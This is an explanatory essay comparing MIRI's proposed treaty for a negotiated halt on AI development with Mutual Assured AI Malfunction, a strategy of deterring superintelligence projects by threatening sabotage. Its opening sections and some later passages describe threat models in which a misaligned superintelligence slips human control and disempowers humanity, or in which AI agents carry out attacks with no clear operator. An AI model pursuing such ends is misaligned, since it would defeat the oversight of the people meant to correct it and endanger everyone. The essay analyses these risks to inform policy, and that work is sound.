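# Negotiated halts and deterrence by sabotage as strategies for preventing superintelligence

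## What are the two strategies, and what danger do both address?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies aim to build systems that surpass people in every area, and since 2023 some researchers have asked how governments could prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. Two prominent proposals are a negotiated halt and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under a negotiated halt, states agree to stop AI development that advances toward superintelligence, verify that everyone has stopped, and enforce the agreement, while safer uses of AI continue. Under MAIM, states need no such agreement, because each deters its rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it.

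### Recursion, decisive advantage and loss of control

Authors define superintelligence slightly differently. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines it as AI that can substantially surpass humanity as a whole in every strategically relevant activity, whether economic, scientific or military. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors a halt.

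Among the possible routes, Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors through fully autonomous AI research. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed would in theory equal a million researchers who never sleep. Real gains could fall far short, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Careful human inspection of each new generation would slow the process greatly, and a state in a race would be reluctant to slow down.

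A fast recursion could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could dominate the world without effective challenge. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly." In their main examples, an AI could end a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by designing a missile defense that works. They distinguish such capabilities from lesser superweapons, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, which would let a state subdue adversaries in many disputes but leave their nuclear deterrent intact.

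A recursion could also end in loss of control, which Barnett and Scher describe as AI systems disempowering humanity, possibly to the point of extinction, while pursuing undesirable goals. A single misbehaving system that engineers can shut down does not qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the default result of running a recursion at full speed with present safeguards. They also describe slower routes, in which companies and armies hand AI one decision after another because competitors have done so, until nobody can take the decisions back.

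Estimates of how likely any of this is rest on expert opinion rather than experiment. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at top AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that 10 percent is already far more risk than governments tolerate from nuclear power or any other industry. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, with officials in an AI race, who might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

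### The shared premise

Both strategies address the danger that a rival state will build a superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it can impose its will on everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger, including the rival. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, makes this argument in nearly these words in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that accepts the argument has reason to prevent the project for its own protection, even if it has no concern for humanity at large and cannot tell how likely the rival is to keep control.

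Barnett and Scher are concerned almost entirely with misalignment, the danger that a superintelligence would have goals its makers did not intend. They assume that a superintelligence built soon would be misaligned, so a Chinese one and an American one would be about equally disastrous. Hendrycks and colleagues give the balance of power as much weight as misalignment.

If the United States and China somehow convinced each other that neither sought a decisive advantage, much of the motive for sabotage would disappear. But Barnett and Scher point out that both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

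The dilemma gives a state a reason to stop its rival's project but not its own, which its leaders may well think safe and benign. Each strategy therefore has to give the state a reason to stop its own project. A halt does this through reciprocity, since the rival will stop only if the state does too, while MAIM relies on the state's fear that the rival will wreck whatever the state builds.

### Doubts about the premise

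Some analysts reject the premise, usually by disputing one of two claims. The first is that AI could rapidly improve itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the danger seriously, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* they report the objection that even the most brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything, and that faster thinking by researchers does not speed up factories. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad as one of the strongest critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion.

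Some also doubt that the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and missiles in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal the leader's secrets before the lead matters much.

Some of these doubts weaken the dilemma more than others. If Fearon is right, a rival that controls its superintelligence becomes a stronger power of a familiar kind, and there is less reason to risk war to stop it. His argument does not reduce the danger of losing control. Slow recursion would do more to ease both fears, since rivals would have time to catch up and engineers would have time to find faults. However, the gradual surrender of decisions that Hendrycks and colleagues describe does not require recursion.

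The evidence so far does not settle how fast a self-reinforcing cycle would move. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in the work AI coding agents now do for AI engineers. But that work is still AI-assisted research, which Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly distinguish from a recursion.

Even if sceptics are right about the technology, the world could still be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike can make governments quick to attack in a crisis, even when the fear is unfounded. MAIM could therefore operate as long as governments believed in the danger, whether or not it was real. A halt would also require governments to believe in the danger, and to believe in it strongly, because they would have to give up real benefits to avoid something they have never seen.

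### Consent or threat

In MIRI's version of the halt, the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids the largest training runs and the research that would lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments will not trust each other, so verification, or checking that each party keeps the agreement, is central to their design. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would track the specialized chips on which frontier AI depends. The halt would last until researchers had shown that they could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues think the halt must cover every country. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if only the two powers paused, someone else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

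MAIM takes its name and much of its logic from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return. It relies on preventive sabotage, meaning covert, cyber or military action to disable an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default, because large datacenters are hard to hide and harder to defend, and rivals have a strong incentive to sabotage them. They add that they are analyzing a situation, not calling for attacks on anyone's facilities. That is partly fair, but they also recommend that states expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects.

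In a negotiated halt, a state holds back because it has promised to and can verify that others are holding back. It also needs a credible promise that nobody will attack or exploit it if it complies. Under MAIM, a state holds back because it expects its project to fail, since rivals would sabotage it. This threat works only while the state's datacenters stay exposed. The two strategies still share some methods. Scher and colleagues would let coalition members disrupt a rogue project if diplomacy and sanctions had failed, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that nobody sabotages a harmless datacenter by mistake.

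Neither camp wants to give up superintelligence forever. "Superintelligence Strategy" envisions the standoff under MAIM giving way to a slow process in which AI systems develop better AI under multilateral supervision, and countries negotiate how to share the benefits.

### Terms from deterrence theory

Strategists distinguish two ways to discourage an act. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as a good lock discourages burglary. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the act succeeds. MAD works by punishment, since an attacker whose first strike hit every target would still lose its own cities. MAIM, despite its name, works mainly by denial, because the would-be monopolist spends a fortune and ends up with a ruined training run. MAIM also includes punishment as a reserve option, through threats against assets unrelated to AI.

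Crisis stability is the absence of an incentive to strike first when tension is high. It fails when each side thinks it will lose the chance to act if it waits. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence a promising alternative to racing, but they warn that the situation would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became so resistant to hacking and covert sabotage that only missiles remained as a threat.

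Breakout time is the time a state needs to go from permitted activity to the prohibited capability. Both strategies depend on it, because inspectors and saboteurs must notice a violation and act before the violator finishes. Both also need a red line, a threshold that triggers a response when a state crosses it. MAIM's main example is an intelligence recursion. MIRI's draft sets a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

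### How the proposals developed

The first widely read proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, combined a negotiated halt with the threat of force. In March 2023, more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Business Insider reported at the time that Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, thought this far too little. His article called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium under an international agreement that he hoped most states would join. He wrote that governments should be ready to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

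Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out a draft treaty that did not provide for the use of force. Its parties would ban any AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and would ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright. They would report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council and negotiate an enforcement agency afterwards.

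Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They were arguing in part against a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI first. They replied that China would not simply wait for such a project to succeed. They also dismissed a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the same hazardous capabilities that would trigger a pause, and because without verification or the threat of force each side would assume that the other was cheating. This is a strong objection to a bare promise, but a weaker one to a halt with inspectors and penalties, which the MIRI draft includes.

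The demand for a ban reached a much wider public in October 2025, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed the work could proceed safely and under control, and the public strongly supported it. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The number of signatories later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The statement did not include a mechanism for the ban. Scher and colleagues proposed one in November with a full treaty text, but conceded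 in the same document that the political will for it did not exist. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree.

### Three tests

Barnett and Scher compared the two strategies in May 2025. They rated the risk of war as low under a halt and high under threats of sabotage, and the risk of losing control as low under a halt and medium under threats of sabotage. They rated the risk of locking in bad values or an authoritarian regime as medium under both. These ratings are their own judgments, and they openly prefer a halt and admit considerable uncertainty about how sabotage would play out.

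The two strategies can be compared more fully on their stability, the trust they require and whether they can be combined. Stability depends on whether states would keep holding back as the technology changes and what they would do in a crisis, including how soon they could detect a breach, whether the response would work and how easily it could lead to war. The trust required is how much each government must take on faith about a rival whose secrets it cannot fully see. If the strategies were combined, the threat of sabotage might hold a treaty together, or it might make states afraid to open their datacenters to inspectors.

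## How would a negotiated halt work?

MIRI's draft agreement has fifteen articles, each with a commentary on its reasoning and precedents in arms control. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that would need revision.

Each member state would promise not to develop superintelligence. Because nobody knows how close to superintelligence developers can safely get, it would also promise not to permit work that materially advances toward it. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly test a system for that ability, so anyone who trains AI beyond the agreed limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

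### A coalition led by two powers

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which sets policy and funds the budget. The Council acts only by consensus, so either power can block any decision. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, reviews training runs and keeps the definitions up to date. In an emergency, its director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

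An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and spread power more widely. Its council would have had fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region, and would have made most decisions by majority. The later draft gives power to fewer states so that the coalition can respond quickly. Most countries would therefore accept limits on their own AI industries without a vote on what those limits are.

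Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join, because of the influence of the United States and China and because only members could own large numbers of AI chips. They propose sanctions against holdouts if necessary. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status is disputed. They suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

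### The limits on training

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted.

The limit is low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the agreement, puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30. The first of these was GPT-4, and the agreement would forbid anyone from repeating its training.

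Scher and colleagues propose a limit on training compute, which inspectors can measure. They would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, which leaves a margin for better ones. Their precedent for setting a limit below what states already have is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

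The agreement would let everyone keep existing AI models, so companies could continue running the versions of ChatGPT and similar services that they had when it took effect. Models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behavior) are already public could not be recalled anyway. Developers could still adapt older models with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, a limit meant to prevent anyone from turning them into much stronger models.

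Before a training run in the monitored range, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the run used only techniques from an approved list, and both countries' inspectors would have to consent in writing before training began. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, including exceptions for some runs above the 10^24 ceiling.

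### Chips

Developers can copy software anywhere, but frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from very few suppliers. The agreement therefore controls training mainly through hardware. Members would place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory might own.

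The cluster limit helps enforce the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A datacenter with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 in under three hours. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone cheating with a small hidden cluster would need a long time to train one forbidden model.

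Owners would keep their chips. Large datacenters could stay where they are, under inspection and monitoring, while owners of small clusters would send their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would reach clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Starting with the largest clusters would secure most AI chips quickly, because most are in a few very large facilities. The smallest clusters are harder to secure. The treaty text gives members 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the appendix's timetable allows two years to find those with between 16 and 100 chips.

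The Technical Body would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and production would stop at any plant it could not monitor. The Council could also cap annual output, because a larger stockpile would shorten a state's breakout time if it left the agreement. Inside the facilities, inspectors would check that chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

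### Limits on research

A limit on training compute would not hold back AI for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed under the 10^24 ceiling could match DeepSeek-R1 after about fifteen months. A single advance can also bring a sudden jump, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

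The agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on methods for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites, on more efficient AI chips and on better ways to manufacture them. The Technical Body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which members must ban. A ban would cover funding, publishing and teaching the research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, climate modeling or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. This distinction will not always be clear, since a technique invented for drug discovery may also make general models cheaper to train.

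Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea," but consider them necessary. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. National agencies would keep in touch with these researchers and penalize violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview them. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did for Soviet weapons scientists.

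In the United States, such a ban might face a constitutional challenge. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive*, which planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works. The case could have tested whether the law violates freedom of speech, but the government dropped it before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be a harder case, because much of it already takes place in public and in private companies.

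### Reaching the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. An appendix describes six stages, which they present as one hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and both countries begin to track their own chips and develop verification methods. The second stage adds secure channels between senior officials, advance notice of major training runs, and yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, including where their datacenters are. In the third stage, the two governments negotiate the limits and run mutual tests of the methods for checking how chips are used.

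The agreement takes effect only in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world uses the halt to work on misalignment and other problems, such as unemployment and the concentration of power. In the sixth, it builds superintelligence safely.

Arms control has often developed in this way, from modest exchanges of information to binding limits, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. But the gradual approach is in tension with the same paper's warning against waiting. With each year of delay, more chips spread around the world and governments have more time to build secret datacenters. Once an AI system can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors will also have to police how people use existing models, which is harder than detecting the training of new ones. The first three stages would prevent none of this. MIRI suggests that a crisis or a near miss could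 suddenly make governments willing to move faster, and a finished text would then save them time.

### How long, and what would end it

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, also has phases but starts with the ban. Countries would immediately pass laws and create institutions to prevent AI that nobody can control. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures. Scientists would lay the foundations for powerful AI under human control only after that. The 2023 treaty draft by Miotti has the same ceiling as MIRI's agreement but applies it differently.

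| Plan | What it bans | For how long | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research toward superintelligence | No fixed term, possibly decades | A long record of success in alignment research, expert consensus on the methods, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring |
| *A Narrow Path* | AI that people cannot control, above all superintelligence | At least 20 years | A mature science of intelligence and AI that is safe by design |
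| Miotti | Developing, possessing or using AI above 10^24 FLOP, and human-level AI or superintelligence at any scale | No fixed term, with a yearly review of the limits | Compelling evidence that a new international agency can build and deploy such systems safely |

Miotti's 2023 draft is much harsher toward existing AI because of its ban on possession and use. Read literally, the ban would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. Rather than restrict research, member states would lower the ceiling as algorithms improved, so models legal one year could become illegal the next. Developers would also have to show that they followed safety rules for any system above 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. The treaty would enter into force once any two states had ratified it, whether or not they were the United States and China.

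All three plans make the end of the halt depend mainly on scientific progress, and how long that will take is unknown. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. One objection is that AI could finish the alignment research sooner. They reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that people would have to trust those systems before knowing how to make them trustworthy.

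The draft agreement only suggests conditions for lifting the halt, and no article sets a test for lifting it or says who would decide. Because changes to the agreement need the consent of both powers, either could keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to proceed. A government that was behind in AI development when the halt began might have a reason to do so.

### What the authors concede

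Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their plan. The world would lose whatever benefits more capable general AI might have brought during the halt, and the AI industry and financial markets would lose money.

The United States would give up its companies' lead in AI models and chip design, because it would have to stop advancing in both fields. The draft also sets a presumption of approval for chip sales between members, which on its face would reverse the American policy of keeping the most advanced chips from China. Sales of chipmaking equipment would still need the consent of both countries.

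Inspections could leak secrets, because American and Chinese officials would review the code and data behind each other's training runs. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data away, and it allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military datacenters. But such exceptions might make the system seem unfair to other members.

The plan could also help authoritarian governments, since it concentrates computing power in a few places and requires states to keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison assumes somebody could control a superintelligence, which they consider unlikely.

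### What would hold it together

Each power has a reason to comply as long as its rival does, and can veto changes to the agreement that would favor the rival. Smaller states gain access to chips and protection from a superintelligence built elsewhere. These benefits matter much more to a government that believes a race would end in disaster for everyone, including the winner, than to one that expects to win safely and so has less reason to keep its promise.

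To verify compliance, the United States and China would each run their own program using their intelligence services, and the Technical Body would share everything it learned with both. Any member could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. The draft allows up to 20 of these a year in each country.

However, the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own soil. In the earlier fifteen-member version, a majority could have ordered such an inspection. The consensus rule also appears to cover formal findings of a violation. The smaller council is therefore more effective against third countries than against the two states most able to build superintelligence. If one of those two suspected the other, it would have to rely on its own intelligence, whistleblowers and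 whatever pressure it could apply alone.

Enforcement would run from sanctions and controls on chip exports to cyberattacks or military force as a last resort, even against a fellow member.

The draft is also meant to discourage withdrawal. A state may leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. This is a standard clause, which Miotti also includes, but with six months' notice. MIRI's version also requires the departing state to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before it leaves. A small country might comply under pressure, but if the United States or China decided that its supreme interests required it to leave, it would have little reason to give up the machines it wanted to use.

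Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards that negotiators could add, such as switches that let each power permanently shut down the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. Members could also keep important datacenters in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

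## How would deterrence by sabotage work?

Under MAIM, rival governments watch each other's AI projects, keep the ability to wreck them, and make it known that they would. They rely only on their own spies and means of pressure, as the United States and China would under MIRI's draft if they suspected each other of cheating.

### From a rival's monopoly to the expectation of sabotage

The original paper drew many objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by going through the argument again step by step. Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety.

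Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that alone had superhuman AI scientists and engineers could deploy new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. They think this pace would matter more than any single weapon. Promises would not reassure the state's rivals. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

A monopoly of this kind requires a long lead, and in 2025 nobody had one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States and said it could very likely steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a six-month lead would matter more during an intelligence recursion. If automated research ran at ten times the present speed, six months would equal five years of work at today's pace. This is why MAIM's main red line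 is a recursion and not simply a large training run. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that companies are planning for a recursion. These statements show what the companies hope for, not that it would work, but the argument requires only that a government cannot stake its security on the companies being wrong.

A recursion would also alarm governments that did not fear being dominated, even the developer's allies, because it could end in loss of control.

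Hendrycks and Khoja think governments would notice in time to care, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rival technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and many may dismiss it as science fiction. The habits of intelligence agencies also don't explain why a president would order an attack on a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless activity. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative was a rival with a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was plainly improving itself at great speed. There is therefore most reason to expect sabotage when everyone can see that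 an AI is improving itself, and much less reason otherwise.

The last step in the argument is that rival states have the means to sabotage a project. Frontier datacenters are too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses only slowly, and would lose ground to competitors in the meantime. Critics doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state, but few dispute that the targets are vulnerable.

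Wildeford and Delaney consider a scenario in which the United States is in the lead. In this scenario, China would rather risk war than live under American domination, so its threat of sabotage is believable. The United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China, so it slows down, probably through a negotiated settlement. *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, unlike an ordinary race, in which each side tries to slow the other while speeding itself up.

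Deterrence by sabotage depends on China fearing subjection more than war, and on the United States fearing war more than giving up an advantage it does not yet have. The second condition looks less likely to hold. Wildeford and Delaney note that a settlement would lock in the present balance of power, which Washington may not want, and that domestic opponents could portray it as giving in to blackmail.

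### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of responses that runs from the mildest to the most violent. Hendrycks and colleagues put espionage at the bottom, where a state only learns what its rival is doing. Covert sabotage, which secretly slows or spoils a project, comes next. The following steps are overt cyberattacks, which the victim cannot mistake for accidents, and then physical strikes on datacenters. The top step is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

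In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, gives several reasons for escalating gradually. A rival that suffers a mild attack has a chance to back down before a worse one. The attacker may not know how well milder methods work until it has tried them. And a government's threats to escalate are more credible if it has already taken milder steps.

Hendrycks expects the lower rungs to be enough. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he called physical strikes "pretty needless" if states develop good enough cyberattacks. The top rung moves from denial to punishment, and Abecassis notes that strategists often consider punishment more likely to escalate.

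### Keeping the threat stable

Deterrence by sabotage could go wrong if a nervous government attacked a harmless datacenter, or if its rival mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Advocates of MAIM therefore want states to combine the threat of sabotage with several restraints.

States would declare their escalation ladders in advance, tie each response to a concrete national security interest, and talk regularly about which AI projects they could not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the red lines have to be exact. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently," and no rival has seemed eager to test that threshold. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct also work without a precise boundary. But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that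 a threat to attack anyone who builds "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) would be too vague to guide anybody. They think talks would make the lines clearer over time, and that if the talks failed, the rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had crossed one.

Vagueness is less dangerous for the power grid, because a blackout is sudden and everyone notices it, whereas AI research advances a little every week. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a separate objection to MAIM, that outsiders might not be able to observe a recursion at all.

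Under MAIM, states would also avoid protecting their AI projects too well, because a state that suddenly moved its chips into a fortified bunker would look as if it were preparing to break out. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks argued that American companies could not keep out a superpower's spies anyway. Trying would take years, he said, and the companies would lose many of their researchers, because a large share are Chinese nationals and few would want to work under military secrecy. Hendrycks and Khoja object only to hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. This would still allow ordinary security, though states would also have to negotiate where that ends.

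Hendrycks also wants datacenters built far from cities. He compares this to the Cold War idea of city avoidance, in which nuclear planners would target military bases and spare the population. An attack on a remote datacenter and its power supply would not cut off a city's electricity, so it would be less likely to start a war.

The remaining measures concern transparency. Hendrycks models them on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed observation flights over their territory because each felt safer when the others could see that it was not preparing an attack. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest technical ways to confirm where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of datacenters. They say that a minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaty but the more stable versions include verification and enforcement, so the regime would come to resemble an agreement as it matured.

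Deterrence is one of three parts of the wider strategy. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping AI chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third is competitiveness, which for the United States includes making more of its own chips instead of relying on Taiwan.

### Does MAIM already exist?

Wildeford and Delaney complain that they cannot tell whether Hendrycks and his co-authors are describing how states will behave or recommending how they should. One defender of MAIM conceded in a comment on their article that the paper could have been clearer about this.

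The paper's claim that MAIM is already the default is stronger than what Hendrycks and Schmidt have said elsewhere. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article for *Time*, they wrote that states "may soon" enter such a relationship, and they expected it to become the default as governments recognized the possibility. Hendrycks told Lawfare in the same month that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and was not claiming that China already thought in these terms.

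The modest version of the descriptive claim, that AI projects are exposed and rivals could have a motive to attack them, is plausible. But deterrence also requires a government to expect sabotage, because it will not hold back for fear of an attack it has never imagined. Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that few officials understood the idea, and that most of the world regarded training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a datacenter as outrageous. Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, nobody could yet point to threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right, but this is a forecast. In the same essay, they call the present default "unstructured preemption," which they want to turn into something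 more stable.

In *Time*, Hendrycks and Schmidt urged the United States to announce that any destabilizing AI project by a rival would provoke a response, to expand its capacity for cyberattacks, and to watch foreign AI programs more closely. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's center, said that policymakers must carry out the whole strategy. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article said more generally that states should work to keep their AI projects vulnerable to one another, even as technology makes them easier to hide or protect.

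A state could also refuse to accept MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might do this by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifying its datacenters and hiding how far its research had advanced. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM without clear red lines. The same defender agreed that these measures would be attractive ways to subvert MAIM. If a leading power can choose to subvert it, the vulnerability of datacenters is not enough to bring MAIM about.

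Some critics object to the policy on principle. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues call the threat to sabotage another country's AI development unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that those who threaten its project are defending themselves. Their reply is persuasive if the project is a bid for dominance. But the rival makes that judgment, often with poor information, and the state that owns the project may sincerely regard it as commercial or defensive.

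### Preemption and retaliation

MAIM is meant to stop a state from completing a dangerous technology, whereas nuclear deterrence is meant to stop a state from using weapons it already has. The Soviet Union could keep thousands of warheads, but the United States threatened to retaliate if it launched them. Under MAIM, any sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, because a state that had already won a decisive advantage could presumably prevent any response. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which they call preemption.

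Strategists usually reserve "preemption" for a strike against an attack that is about to happen, and use "prevention" when the danger is further off. Sabotaging recursive self-improvement that was still months from producing superintelligence would fall somewhere between the two. Advocates of deterrence by sabotage have not always kept their terms distinct. In their *Time* article they promise "retaliation" against destabilizing projects, but they mean that the project itself provokes the sabotage, whether or not its owner has attacked anybody.

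Wildeford and Delaney judge MAIM against seven features that, in their view, made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will very likely survive the first strike and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and all sides understand these facts. Wildeford and Delaney find all seven features missing or doubtful for AI. They argue, for example, that nobody knows whether a country could still hit back after an attack by advanced AI. They also warn that the victim might not know whom to punish, because an AI could imitate the coding style of another nation's hackers, or a swarm of AI agents might attack with no clear operator behind it.

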